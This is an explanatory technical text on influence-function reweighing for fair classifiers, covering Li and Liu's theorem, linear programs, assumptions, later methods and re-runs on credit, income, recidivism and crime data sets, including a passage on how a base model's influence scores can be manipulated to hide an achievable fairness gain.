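1. Let p = Σ wᵢgᵢ be the combined push from a reweighing. Each estimated effect is the product of p and a fixed vector: u · p for the gap and v · p for the loss. The third condition, together with the fact that H is invertible, ensures that u and v are not multiples of each other. The pushes that lower the gap fill one half of the space, and those that lower the loss fill another half. These halves overlap unless u and v point in exactly opposite directions, which the condition rules out. One push in the overlap is p = −(u/|u| + v/|v|).

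2. The fourth condition guarantees that some w produces this push. However, some of its entries may be negative, which would mean giving those examples more weight.

3. Adding the same constant c to every entry changes the push by c Σ gᵢ. This is zero, because the training gradients cancel (exactly so only if there is no regularization, or if the penalty is part of each example's loss). Intuitively, the best model stays the same if every example counts half as much. The bank can therefore raise all the entries until the smallest is zero.

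4. Dividing every entry by the largest one brings them all between 0 and 1. Both effects shrink or grow by the same factor, so they keep their signs.

For instance, if three training examples have weights w = (0.3, −0.2, 0.1), adding 0.2 to each gives (0.5, 0, 0.3), and dividing by 0.5 then gives (1, 0, 0.6).

The influence function becomes exact as the change in the weights shrinks, so a small enough version of this reweighing would also lower the substitute gap and the validation loss after actual retraining. Li and Liu prove the same result for demographic parity.

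The proof doesn't use the hypothesis about wrong labels. The theorem could hold even for perfectly labelled data, because it depends on the difference between what suits the training set and what suits the validation set.

Li and Liu argue that their result doesn't contradict the trade-offs proved by Zhao and Gordon and by Menon and Williamson, because those apply to a fixed distribution and reweighing changes the distribution of the training data. But the bank uses the model on the same population of applicants, so the trade-off curve for that population still limits what reweighing can achieve.

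### Choosing the weights

The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. To find them, Li and Liu solve a linear program, which is a problem of minimising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Standard software can solve such problems exactly, even with thousands of unknowns. Theirs is to

minimise Σ wᵢ

subject to Σ wᵢ I_fair(i) = −f,

Σ wᵢ I_util(i) ≤ 0, and

0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1,

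where f is the baseline's gap. In words, the bank removes as little weight as possible, closes the estimated gap, and doesn't raise the estimated loss. Removing little weight helps the result carry over from the validation set to new people. The limit wᵢ ≤ 1 prevents negative weights, which would reward the model for fitting an example badly. Li and Liu could also have let weights rise above 1, but they saw no clear benefit from this in practice.

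Suppose that the gap is 0.04 and that there are four training examples whose weights the bank might change:

| Example | Effect of removal on the gap | Effect of removal on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| B | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| C | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| D | +0.01 | −0.03 |

Removing A improves both quantities, but closes only three quarters of the gap. Removing four fifths of C's weight would close all of it, but the loss would rise. The best solution combines the two:

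| Weight removed | Total removed | Change in the gap | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/5 of C | 0.80 | −0.04 | +0.032 |
| All of A, 1/2 of B | 1.50 | −0.04 | −0.005 |
| All of A, 1/5 of C | 1.20 | −0.04 | −0.002 |
| 16/17 of A, 4/17 of C | 1.18 | −0.04 | 0 |

For the last row, the change in the gap is −(0.03 × 16 + 0.05 × 4)/17 = −0.68/17 = −0.04. The change in the loss is (−0.01 × 16 + 0.04 × 4)/17 = 0.

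We can check that no other solution removes less weight by giving each example 5 points for every 0.01 by which its removal lowers the gap and 2 points for every 0.01 by which it lowers the loss, and subtracting points at the same rates for increases. A scores 15 + 2 = 17, B scores 10 − 2 = 8, C scores 25 − 8 = 17, and D scores −5 + 6 = 1. Any solution has to lower the gap by 0.04 without raising the loss, so it needs at least 20 points. No example provides more than 17 points per unit of weight, so the bank must remove at least 20/17, or about 1.18. The solution above removes exactly this much. In the retraining, A would count for 1/17 of its original weight, C for 13/17, and B and D fully.

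In this solution, the reduction in loss from A exactly offsets the increase from C, so the estimated loss does not change. Even a small error in the estimates could therefore mean that improving fairness raises the actual loss.

### When the gap is too large to close

The linear program may have no solution. With these four examples, the largest reduction in the gap that doesn't raise the loss is 0.0775, so the bank could not close a gap of 0.10. In such cases, Li and Liu use a fallback program, which reduces the gap as much as possible:

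minimise Σ wᵢ I_fair(i)

subject to Σ wᵢ I_util(i) ≤ 0,

Σ wᵢ ≤ αN, and

0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1.

Here N is the number of training examples, and α limits the share of the total weight that the bank may remove. With α = ½, the bank could remove two units of weight from the four examples. Its best choice is to remove all of A, 4/7 of C and 3/7 of D, which lowers the gap by about 0.054. Removing some of D widens the gap slightly but lowers the loss, which allows the bank to remove more of C.

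Li and Liu try the fallback program only if the main one fails, because the fallback can overshoot. If the gap were 0.04, a reduction of 0.054 would reverse it, and the model would favour the group it used to disadvantage.

### Allowing for errors in the estimates

Since influence functions are less accurate for large changes, Li and Liu add two tuning constants to the main program. Li and Liu replace its first two conditions with

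Σ wᵢ I_fair(i) ≤ −(1 − β)f and

Σ wᵢ I_util(i) ≤ γM.

M is the lowest possible value of the estimated change in the loss, the sum of all the negative I_util(i). If β is 0.5, the program needs to close only half of the estimated gap. If γ is 0.2, it must lower the estimated loss by at least a fifth of the largest possible reduction.

In the four-example problem, M is −0.01 − 0.03 = −0.04. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the program must lower the gap by 0.02 and the loss by 0.008. It removes 68% of A's weight and 4% of D's, and doesn't change the weights of B and C.

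The constant β relaxes the fairness condition, while γ tightens the condition on the loss. This fits the errors that Koh and colleagues found. If the estimated effects on the gap are too small, a reweighing that is estimated to close half of it may actually close much more. Reductions in the loss may not be underestimated in the same way, so it makes sense to require a larger estimated reduction than would otherwise be needed.

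Li and Liu start with both constants at zero and first adjust β until the gap on the validation set is satisfactory. They then raise γ until utility there is about what it was originally, and make finer adjustments to β. For logistic regression they settled on these values:

| Data set | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | β = 0, γ = 0 | β = 0.5, γ = 0 |
| Adult | β = 0.5, γ = 0.2 | β = 0.8, γ = 0.3 |
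| COMPAS | β = 0.2, γ = 0.1 | β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 |

For demographic parity on Adult, the program therefore had to close only a fifth of the estimated gap. On a fourth data set, about crime in US communities, Li and Liu used the fallback program and let it remove up to 10% of the total weight.

The last step is to retrain the model with the new weights. The influence estimates are used only to choose those weights, so errors in the estimates can lead to poor weights but cannot distort the measured performance of the final model. The retrained model is an ordinary classifier that doesn't need a separate threshold for each group. For neural networks, whose loss is not convex, Li and Liu calculate influence only for the last layer and retrain only that layer.

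### Later methods based on influence

Later researchers have used the same estimates but chosen the weights differently, and many dropped the explicit limit on the loss. Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, avoid retraining. Their method ranks the training examples by how much each one widens the gap, drops the worst k, and adds the estimated effect of removing them, Σ H⁻¹gᵢ over the dropped examples, directly to the parameters. It chooses k by the gap on the validation set. This is useful when retraining takes a lot of compute, but any error in the estimates carries over to the final model.

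Sattigeri and colleagues also considered a version that drops an example only if doing so is expected to lower both the gap and the loss. They saw no consistent benefit in early experiments and did not pursue it. This is mild evidence that their method, at least, does not need an explicit limit on the loss.

*FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022) allows weights to rise as well as fall. Wang and colleagues choose the weights that minimise the squared differences between the groups' true positive rates and true negative rates, as estimated on the validation set, plus a penalty on the size of the weight changes. They then retrain the model. They set no separate condition on the loss, arguing that small changes in the weights can have only a limited effect on it. They object that Li and Liu's linear program would be too slow for large neural networks. They also stress that FairIF needs group membership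 only for the validation set, though this is also true of Li and Liu's algorithm as written.

The methods would make different changes when applied to the four examples and the gap of 0.04. The table uses the same estimated effects for each method and assumes that FairIF targets only this gap, with a very small penalty.

| Method | Change in weight | Remaining gap | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
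| Influence reweighing | A −94%, C −24% | 0 | 0 |
| Fair infinitesimal jackknife | C −100% | 0.01, reversed | +0.040 |
| FairIF | A −31%, B −21%, C −51%, D +10% | 0 | +0.023 |

The jackknife drops C first because C has the largest effect on the gap. It then stops, because dropping A as well would create a gap of 0.04 in the other direction. FairIF changes each weight in proportion to the example's effect on the gap, regardless of the effect on the loss. Both methods may preserve accuracy in practice, but neither is designed to guarantee it.

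IFFair, which Yang and colleagues published in December 2025, again limits how much utility can be lost. It estimates how removing an example would change each group's total loss. One of its two versions, IFFair-Uniform, selects the examples whose removal should lower the disadvantaged group's loss and raise the other group's, and gives them all the same new weight, between 0 and 1. It chooses the weight that minimises a combined score for several fairness gaps without reducing utility by more than a set percentage. The method therefore allows a small loss of utility unless that percentage is zero.

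IFFair-Diverse selects every example whose removal should help the disadvantaged group more than the other group, and gives each one its own weight. It finds these weights with a linear program much like Li and Liu's. It sets its fairness target as a share of the largest estimated improvement, while Li and Liu use a share of the gap.

Yang and colleagues define each example's influence on the two groups using the groups' losses on the training data. If the model is fully trained and has no regularization, the two influences are equal and opposite, because the groups' training gradients cancel. Removing an example would then raise one group's estimated loss by as much as it lowers the other's, leaving the total unchanged.

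Training examples can also be altered instead of reweighed. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, estimate the effect of changing an example's label, group or features. They replace the gradient gᵢ in the influence formula with the difference between the gradients of the original and altered examples. Changing a label is the more direct remedy if the label is wrong. When Li and Liu tried changing labels on Adult, it could change the substitute gap more than reweighing did. But it also means training on altered records, which Li and Liu set out to avoid.

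All of these methods start from a model trained without a fairness constraint. If the bank's model was trained with one, changing an example's weight also changes how the constraint shapes the parameters, and the usual influence formula omits this effect. *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (2026) adapts influence estimates to such models and applies them to a face-image classifier trained with a limit on the disparity between racial groups.

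## Which assumptions does that promise depend on?

Under the conditions of Li and Liu's theorem, some reweighing narrows the estimated gap without raising the estimated loss. The conditions on the model and the training data usually hold, or do little harm when they fail. But the result covers only a small step, judged on the validation set, and that step avoids raising the loss only if the baseline model had room for improvement.

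### A loss with a single lowest point

Influence functions need a loss that is twice differentiable, because they use its curvature, and strictly convex, so that training always ends at the same parameters. Decision trees have no gradients, so the theory does not cover them. Logistic regression has a smooth loss, but not always a strictly convex one. Suppose a model has an intercept, a feature for "man" and a feature for "woman". Adding 1 to both features' parameters and subtracting 1 from the intercept changes no prediction, so many sets of parameters fit equally well. If a linear rule separates repayers from defaulters perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the parameters grow and never reaches a minimum. An L2 penalty, which grows with the square of the parameters, solves both problems, and Li and Liu use one for logistic regression on every data set.

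Li and Liu keep the loss convex in a neural network by retraining only the last layer, which is in effect a logistic regression on features that the earlier layers compute. The theorem therefore covers only models with those features. If the earlier layers have discarded the information that distinguishes reliable younger borrowers from unreliable ones, retraining the last layer cannot recover it.

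### Enough variety in the training data

The training gradients must span as many dimensions as the model has parameters. In logistic regression, the gradient of an example is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability, y the label and x the list of features. Since p is never exactly 0 or 1, this requirement fails only if some features are redundant or never vary. Li and Liu consider the condition mild when the examples are varied and far outnumber the parameters.

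| Data set | Training examples | Features | L2 penalty (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 600 | 56 | 5.85 |
| Adult | 22,622 | 102 | 2.26 |
| COMPAS | 3,700 | 433 | 37.00 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,196 | 122 | 25.79 |

COMPAS has one feature for every eight or nine training examples, so some features probably describe very few defendants. If a category appears in the validation data but not in the training data, the model cannot learn about it, however the training examples are reweighed. This usually does little harm, because reweighing can still change the other parameters.

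### The penalty and the proof

The L2 penalty creates a separate problem for the proof, which turns negative weight changes into positive ones by adding the same constant to all of them. Adding the constant has no effect if the training gradients sum to zero. With a penalty of ½λ|θ|², however, training stops where the gradients and λθ̂ together sum to zero, so the gradients alone sum to −λθ̂ rather than zero. Li and Liu's formulas contain no penalty. Koh and colleagues write the penalty as a term separate from the examples, so it keeps its full strength when examples lose weight.

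The earlier model that predicts one income for everybody shows the difference. The five incomes were $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $110,000. A penalty with λ = 5 lowers the best prediction from $50,000 to $25,000. Halving every person's weight would leave the prediction without the penalty at $50,000 but lower the prediction with it to about $16,700, because the penalty would then count twice as much relative to the data.

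The bank can still raise this prediction by removing the person who earns $20,000, or lower it by removing anyone else. But with λ = 15, the best prediction would be $12,500, which is below every income, so removing anyone would lower it further. If fairness required a higher prediction, the bank couldn't reach it by downweighting, and the theorem's conclusion would be false.

Logistic regression is safer because the sign of p − y depends only on the label, however strong the penalty. So downweighting can push the parameters in every direction if the features are not redundant and no linear rule separates the two classes, even one that leaves some people exactly on the boundary. Rare categories can violate the second condition. If all five defendants with a certain charge were rearrested, reweighing can weaken the model's reliance on that charge but not strengthen it. A suitable reweighing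 will usually exist anyway, since the bank needs only one change to the parameters that lowers both the gap and the loss. Li and Liu's proof also works if the bank divides the penalty among the examples, so that reducing an example's weight also reduces its share of the penalty.

### Where the free improvement comes from

The theorem also requires that the gap is not at a local optimum and that its gradient is linearly independent of the gradient of the validation loss. The second condition makes the first redundant, because linear independence already rules out a zero gradient.

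If the two gradients point the same way, the condition fails, but this doesn't harm the bank because the gap and the loss fall together. If they point in exactly opposite directions, as they usually do for a model on the trade-off curve, every small change that narrows the gap raises the loss. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that a model off the curve can move towards it. The curve here is the one for the smooth substitutes on the validation set.

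In a model with 102 parameters, two gradients are almost never exactly opposite, so the theorem nearly always applies. But the theorem sets no minimum for the improvement. If the gradients are 170° apart, the best change that doesn't raise the loss narrows the gap only 17% as fast as the best unrestricted change of the same size.

Linear independence also fails if the baseline already minimises the validation loss. The gradient of that loss is then zero, so every example's estimated influence on it is zero. The linear program would therefore treat every reweighing as harmless. Raising γ, the constant that tightens the condition on the loss, would not help, because the largest estimated reduction is also zero. But any move away from the minimum raises the loss, roughly in proportion to the square of the distance. The influence formula uses only the slope at the baseline, so it does not capture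 this rise.

Suppose the bank moves the parameters along a line that narrows the gap. The table uses invented numbers to compare a baseline whose validation loss falls at first along this line with one whose validation loss is already as low as possible.

| Reduction in the gap | Loss could still fall: estimated change | Loss could still fall: actual change | Loss already lowest: estimated change | Loss already lowest: actual change |
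|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.010 | −0.005 | 0 | +0.005 |
| 0.10 | −0.020 | 0 | 0 | +0.020 |
| 0.15 | −0.030 | +0.015 | 0 | +0.045 |

Without losing accuracy, the first baseline can narrow its gap by 0.10, and the second cannot narrow its gap at all. They differ in slack, the amount by which a baseline's loss could still fall. Along this line, the first baseline has a slack of 0.005. With a quarter of that slack, it could still narrow the gap by 0.05 without losing accuracy, so even a slightly imperfect baseline may allow a visible gain in fairness.

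The table also shows why estimated reductions in the loss are less trustworthy than estimated increases. Koh and colleagues found that the curvature of the loss on a test example always adds to the true change. The loss can therefore rise even when the estimated change is zero, and raising γ above zero leaves a margin for this.

Slack exists because the baseline minimises the training loss plus a penalty rather than the validation loss. Some of it comes from chance in the training sample, and some from a penalty that is too strong or too weak. More training data would reduce the first part, and Li and Liu reduced the second by choosing the penalty on the validation set. A bank could also use the slack without reweighing, by adjusting the parameters directly to fit the validation data, and by the same argument it could expect the same small improvement.

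### Smooth substitutes for decisions

The theorem concerns smooth substitutes for accuracy and the fairness gap, but applicants are affected by the bank's actual decisions. A substitute for the fairness gap can show a gap where none exists, as in the earlier example with average losses of 0.11 and 0.36. It can also miss a real gap: *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) gives an example in which a linear substitute is zero while the rates of positive predictions differ by 0.25.

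Li and Liu's substitute for equal opportunity can fail in the same way. Suppose ten older repayers all have a predicted probability of 0.6. Eight of ten younger repayers have a probability of 0.9, and the other two have 0.12. The average loss is about 0.51 in both groups, so influence reweighing would correct almost nothing. But the bank would approve all ten older repayers and only eight of the younger ones.

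*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) found that the mismatch tends to be larger for unbounded substitutes. The substitute for equal opportunity is unbounded because the logarithmic loss grows without limit as the predicted probability of the recorded outcome approaches zero, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate it. The substitute for demographic parity is bounded because it uses average predictions, which lie between 0 and 1. A poor substitute also makes it hard to meet a chosen limit on unfairness. In the experiments of *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025), models trained with loose substitutes had levels of unfairness far from the requested limit. Rescaling the substitutes brought those levels much closer to the limit when it was strict.

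Utility has the same problem, because a correction can satisfy the program's condition on the loss and still make the classifier less accurate. Suppose two people would repay, and the model gives them repayment probabilities of 0.01 and 0.51. Their total loss is 5.28, and the bank approves only the second. If reweighing changes the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.49, the loss falls to 3.71, but the bank now refuses both.

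### Removing many examples at once

Li and Liu checked their influence estimates using groups of 250 training examples, each about 1.1% of Adult's training set, but their method sometimes removes more than that. They allowed it to remove up to 2% of the training examples' total weight in one neural network experiment on Adult, and up to 10% on Communities and Crime.

The main source of error is that the influence formula uses the Hessian, or curvature, of the original training loss. Removing examples usually makes the loss flatter, so the parameters move further than the formula predicts. A single Newton step corrects for this by using the Hessian of the remaining examples. In the unpenalised income example, the influence estimate after removing the top earner was −60,000/5 = −$12,000. The Newton step gives −60,000/4 = −$15,000, which is exactly right. The step is exact whenever the loss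 is quadratic, and Koh and colleagues found it very accurate for most of their logistic regressions too. But as *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) points out, every new set of examples requires another matrix inversion, and the effects of individual examples no longer add up, which they must for a linear program.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analysed how the errors grow as more examples are removed. Older guarantees relied on a strong penalty, so they mean little for the weak penalties researchers use in practice. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved a result that doesn't need a strong penalty, for logistic regression with normally distributed features. When the k removed examples are those for which the estimate is worst, the error grows at most with k², apart from logarithmic factors, once k exceeds the number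 of parameters. Removing twice as many examples could then make the error four times as large. The proof requires both k and the number of parameters to be far below the square root of the number of training examples. On Adult, that square root is about 150 and the model has 102 features, so the result is only a rough guide.

The worst case matters here because influence reweighing doesn't pick examples at random. Koh and colleagues constructed a data set of 120 examples with 60 features and searched it for pairs where the influence formula would wrongly estimate the effect of removing them. For some of these pairs, the influence estimate and the Newton estimate had opposite signs. A linear program isn't designed to find such errors, but it favours examples whose estimated effects are good, and some of those estimates will be good only by mistake.

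Rubinstein and Hopkins also propose a correction that takes little compute. It adjusts each example's estimate for the change in curvature that removing the example would cause, then multiplies the total by n/(n − k). In tests that removed random examples from synthetic data and film reviews, it was much more accurate than ordinary influence functions. The correction still sums the individual effects before the final multiplication, so a later version of influence reweighing could probably use it.

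### Fitting the validation set

Li and Liu choose β from ten values and γ from five, using the same validation set they also use to compute the influences. On German Credit, this set has only 200 people. If 50 of them were younger people with good credit risk and the model approved 80% of these, that rate would typically vary by about six percentage points by chance.

Standard large-sample theory gives a rough idea of how much of the slack on the validation set would also exist on new people. Suppose a bank trains an unpenalized logistic regression with D parameters on n people, and the model has the right form. On new people, its average loss will be about D/2n above the lowest such a model could reach. On a validation set of m people, its average loss will be about D/2n + D/2m above the lowest such a model could reach on that set. The D/2m term reflects only the peculiarities of those m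 people.

With Li and Liu's usual split, m is a third of n, so three quarters of the apparent slack would not be real. A reweighing that exploited all of the apparent slack would triple the excess loss on new people. This exaggerates the danger, because Li and Liu use a penalty and remove as little weight as possible, but it shows why an improvement on the validation set is weak evidence of improvement on new people. The real slack, D/2n, would be about 0.047 on German Credit and 0.002 on Adult. German Credit, the smaller data set, therefore has more room for improvement without losing accuracy, but its validation set is less reliable for finding that improvement.

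Other fairness methods have similar trouble with new data. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) tested several that add a fairness constraint to neural network training. On COMPAS, with gender as the protected attribute, the models were noticeably less fair on test data than on training data, especially when the training set was small. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which constrained networks were even less fair on the test set than the baseline. The researchers who ran them suspected that the networks fitted the training data so well that they looked fair on it regardless. Influence reweighing avoids this problem by measuring the gap on validation data, but it can overfit to that data instead.

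### Unequal base rates

Li and Liu concede that their method cannot overcome the limit that unequal base rates set on demographic parity. Their theorem is consistent with this limit because it guarantees only a small improvement from wherever the model starts. If the bank repeated the procedure, the model would end up on the trade-off curve, where narrowing the gap further would reduce accuracy, and much of the gap might remain. On Adult, where ordinary classifiers make far more mistakes than the base rates require, a model would probably reach that curve well before the base rates alone would stop it.

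### Who trains the base model

Influence scores also depend on the honesty of whoever trains the base model, the classifier used to calculate them. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, tested this on Li and Liu's method with Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. They altered the base model without changing any of its decisions, so its accuracy stayed the same. This distorted the influence scores, and the method chose worse weights. Models retrained with those weights were about as accurate as models retrained using the unaltered base model, but their demographic parity gaps were up to 16 percentage points larger.

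The manipulation works because the influence formula assumes that the base model minimises the training loss, and many other models make the same decisions without minimising that loss. An auditor who only compares decisions would therefore not notice it. Yadav and colleagues suggest checking whether the model is at a minimum, or requiring a cryptographic proof of honest training. An auditor with access to the training data could check that the gradients, including the penalty's, sum to zero. Training a new base model and recalculating the weights would be a more thorough test. It would also detect the problem if an honest bank had stopped training too early.

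The manipulation can hide that a fairer model was available with no loss of accuracy, although an auditor can still measure the gap in the final model on fresh data. A lender accused of discrimination might report that it tried influence reweighing and the gap barely moved. Unless someone else has retrained the base model, this is weak evidence that the gap can't be corrected without losing much accuracy.

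## What did tests on credit, income and recidivism data find?

In Li and Liu's own tests, influence reweighing usually made a classifier fairer without making it less accurate. Two later papers, each proposing a rival method, tested it again with mixed results. On German Credit and COMPAS, the changes in accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance. On Adult, which has many more records, accuracy sometimes held steady and sometimes fell by almost two percentage points.

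### The original experiments

Li and Liu used German Credit, Adult, COMPAS and Communities and Crime. Each record in Communities and Crime describes a US community, and the classifier predicts whether violent crime there is low. The communities are split into two groups, those where more than 6% of residents are black and those where fewer are. The groups' base rates are 88.7% and 53.7%, much further apart than in the other data sets.

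The tests used logistic regression on all four data sets, and also a two-layer neural network on Adult and COMPAS, which have more records than the other two. They compared influence reweighing with eight other methods, including Kamiran and Calders' group weights, Feldman and colleagues' repair of the features, and two kinds of adversarial training. Every method started from the same base model and inputs.

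They report that nine of their plots (panels A to I) show a smaller gap with unchanged or slightly higher accuracy. In two others (J and K), the method was much fairer but slightly less accurate. Most of the competing methods lost accuracy whenever they became fairer.

Panel G is an exception, because most of the rival methods also improved both accuracy and fairness there. When many unrelated corrections all beat the baseline, the most likely explanation is that the baseline was poor. An improvement in both measures in that panel is therefore weaker evidence for influence reweighing in particular.

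On Adult, the reweighed logistic regression beat the baseline on both accuracy and fairness only after Li and Liu tuned β and γ. The first version fell short because the influence estimates were inaccurate for large groups of examples.

The main claim is about equal opportunity. For demographic parity, most of the tuned settings made only a partial correction, so a result that loses no accuracy can still leave much of the gap.

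The plots show error bars for the neural networks, from five training runs with different random seeds, but none for logistic regression, which gives the same result every time it is trained on the same data. The logistic regression results are still uncertain, because a different random split of the 1,000 people in German Credit would have produced a different model and test set. The plots don't show how much the results would have changed.

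### A re-run on the same four data sets

Yang and colleagues tested the method, under the name "CostFree", alongside IFFair. They ran one version aimed at demographic parity and another at error rates. The table below shows the accuracies for logistic regression. Its last two columns assume that the test sets were the same size as Li and Liu's, which fits the reported figures.

| Data set | Baseline | Demographic parity version | Error-rate version | Change in correct predictions, demographic parity version | Change in correct predictions, error-rate version |
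|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 66.00% | 64.50% | 66.00% | −3 of 200 | 0 |
| Communities and Crime | 82.21% | 79.70% | 81.95% | −10 of 399 | −1 |
| COMPAS | 65.21% | 64.96% | 64.96% | −3 of 1,233 | −3 |
| Adult | 82.58% | 80.74% | 82.60% | about −277 of 15,060 | about +3 |

The demographic parity version was less accurate than the baseline on all four data sets. The error-rate version matched or slightly beat the baseline on two and was slightly less accurate on the other two.

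But "error rate" here means the false positive rate, whereas Li and Liu equalise the true positive rate. The re-run therefore doesn't test the criterion their main claim is about.

The German Credit baseline is also weak. About 70% of the people in that data set are good risks, so a bank that approved everyone would be right more often than this logistic regression and would have no fairness gap. The model ranked people well, so its scores don't explain the low accuracy. Its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random good risk above a random bad one, was 0.80.

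The same thing happened on a data set about bank customers, where logistic regression had an AUC of 0.97 but an accuracy of only 70%, while a neural network had an accuracy of 97%. The logistic regression's threshold or class weights were probably not set to maximise accuracy. If so, part of the room to correct disparities without losing accuracy came from a mistake that the bank could have fixed by moving one threshold.

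The neural network results for Adult and COMPAS include the gaps:

| Data set and version | Demographic parity gap | False positive rate gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, baseline | 0.193 | 0.113 | 84.24% |
| Adult, demographic parity version | 0.168 | 0.056 | 84.22% |
| Adult, error-rate version | 0.160 | 0.021 | 84.02% |
| COMPAS, baseline | 0.160 | 0.080 | 62.04% |
| COMPAS, demographic parity version | 0.103 | 0.053 | 61.03% |
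| COMPAS, error-rate version | 0.111 | 0.044 | 61.18% |

On Adult, the error-rate version removed about four fifths of the gap it targeted and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. The demographic parity version lost almost no accuracy but removed only 13% of its gap, less than the error-rate version did while targeting a different gap. Li and Liu's settings for this case allow the method to remove at most 2% of the training weight. If Yang and colleagues used the same settings, that limit would explain why so little changed.

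On COMPAS, both versions cut their group gaps by a third to a half and lost about one point of accuracy. The baseline network was three points less accurate than logistic regression, so a bank or court that wanted accuracy would not have started from it.

Yang and colleagues used seven data sets, but they report influence reweighing on only four with logistic regression and two with neural networks. Li and Liu had already tested exactly these combinations, so the re-run is a useful check on the original results but adds no evidence about new data sets.

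Yang and colleagues were also comparing a competing method with their own. They report that theirs was the only one that never widened a gap in the logistic regression tests. They may well be right, but researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than a rival's.

### A re-run over fifty random splits

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023), in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*, proposed weights based on Shapley values, which measure an example's average contribution over all subsets of the training data. They compared their method with six others, including influence reweighing. They randomly split each data set 50 times, using 70% of the records for training and 15% each for validation and testing, and averaged the results, which guards against a lucky split.

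Their classifier was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

| Data set and groups | Accuracy: baseline | Accuracy: reweighed | Equal opportunity gap: baseline | Equal opportunity gap: reweighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 70.4% | 70.4% | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| German Credit, sex | 69.7% | 69.7% | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Adult, sex | 80.3% | 78.7% | 0.451 | 0.159 |
| Adult, race | 80.3% | 79.7% | 0.164 | 0.042 |
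| COMPAS, sex | 66.6% | 66.3% | 0.158 | 0.129 |
| COMPAS, race | 66.3% | 66.0% | 0.184 | 0.165 |

On Adult, influence reweighing closed about two thirds of the gap between men and women, but accuracy fell by 1.6 points and was significantly below that of the most accurate method in the comparison. On COMPAS, accuracy fell by 0.3 points and was not significantly below the best, but the gaps hardly shrank. The Adult result is the clearest evidence against a general claim that equal opportunity can be achieved without losing accuracy.

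Still, the loss of accuracy may not have been necessary. Kamiran and Calders' much simpler group weights reached 79.0% accuracy and left an equal opportunity gap between men and women of only 0.002. So influence reweighing did not achieve the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness in this test.

The German Credit rows don't seem to be a real test of the method. The average accuracy, the gaps and the reported spreads all match the baseline's to the last digit. If the method had removed examples in any of the 50 splits, some of these would almost certainly have changed. The weights probably never changed, perhaps because the program failed or found no usable solution.

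The conditions were also unfavourable to influence reweighing. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver reused the published values of β, γ and the L2 penalty instead of tuning them. Li and Liu had chosen those values for 102 features on Adult and 433 on COMPAS, while the re-run had 18 and 10. The influence formula needs a smooth model, so weights chosen with it may not suit decision trees. The re-run is fair evidence of how the method performs with its published settings, but weaker evidence of how well it could perform with careful tuning.

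The results also depend on the measure of utility. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver argue that accuracy is unsuitable for data sets where one outcome is much more common, and also report macro-F1. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of that class that are right) and recall (the share of its members that the model finds). Macro-F1 averages the scores of both classes, so the rarer one counts equally. On Adult, the same corrections did not lower macro-F1, which went from 0.680 to 0.681 when the groups were men and women, and from 0.682 to 0.685 when they were racial groups.

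Li and Liu also noticed that the weights were always 0 or 1, so the method deletes examples instead of reducing their influence. This is because, if a linear program has a solution, it has one in which the number of weights strictly between 0 and 1 is at most the number of conditions, not counting the limits on each weight. Standard solvers normally return such a solution. Their main program has two such conditions, one for the gap and one for the loss. In the earlier four-example problem, the best solution had two partial weights, because it removed 16/17 of A and 4/17 of C. With 22,622 training examples, there would still be at most two, and the rest would be 0 or 1.

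In a further experiment, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver removed training examples in order of their estimated harm to fairness, half a percent at a time, until 15% of the data was gone. They retrained the model at each step and used random removal as a control. Removing examples by influence worked well for improving fairness on Adult, but poorly on COMPAS and German Credit. The estimates therefore seem most useful on the largest data set, although German Credit should in theory have the most room for improvement because its training set is small.

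### Which differences are larger than chance?

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is p and the bank tests it on n people. The measured accuracy then has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of the logistic regression baselines' accuracy is 3.3 percentage points on German Credit, 1.9 on Communities and Crime, 1.4 on COMPAS and 0.3 on Adult. The difference in accuracy between two models tested on separate sets of the same size would have a standard error about 1.4 times as large.

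But researchers normally test both models on the same people, and this allows a sharper comparison. A test set with many unpredictable borrowers lowers both accuracies, and most of that bad luck cancels out in the difference. When two classifiers disagree about a person, exactly one of them is right, so only the disagreements matter. If the correction has no real effect on accuracy, each disagreement is like a coin toss. With m disagreements, the standard error of the difference is

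√m/n.

The table shows how much this helps if the two models disagree about 5% of people, an invented but plausible figure. Each margin is 1.96 standard errors, so chance alone would produce a larger difference about one time in twenty.

| Data set | People in the test set | Margin with separate test sets | Margin with the same test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 200 | 9.3 points | 3.1 points |
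| Communities and Crime | 399 | 5.3 points | 2.2 points |
| COMPAS | 1,233 | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Adult | 15,060 | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |

Yang and colleagues don't report how often their models disagreed, but the net changes are enough to judge several cases. On German Credit and COMPAS, the demographic parity version made three fewer correct predictions than the baseline on each dataset. The evidence of a real loss would be strongest if the models disagreed only three times and the baseline was right every time. But even if both models were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, all three disagreements would favor the same model a quarter of the time, so neither result is good evidence of a real loss.

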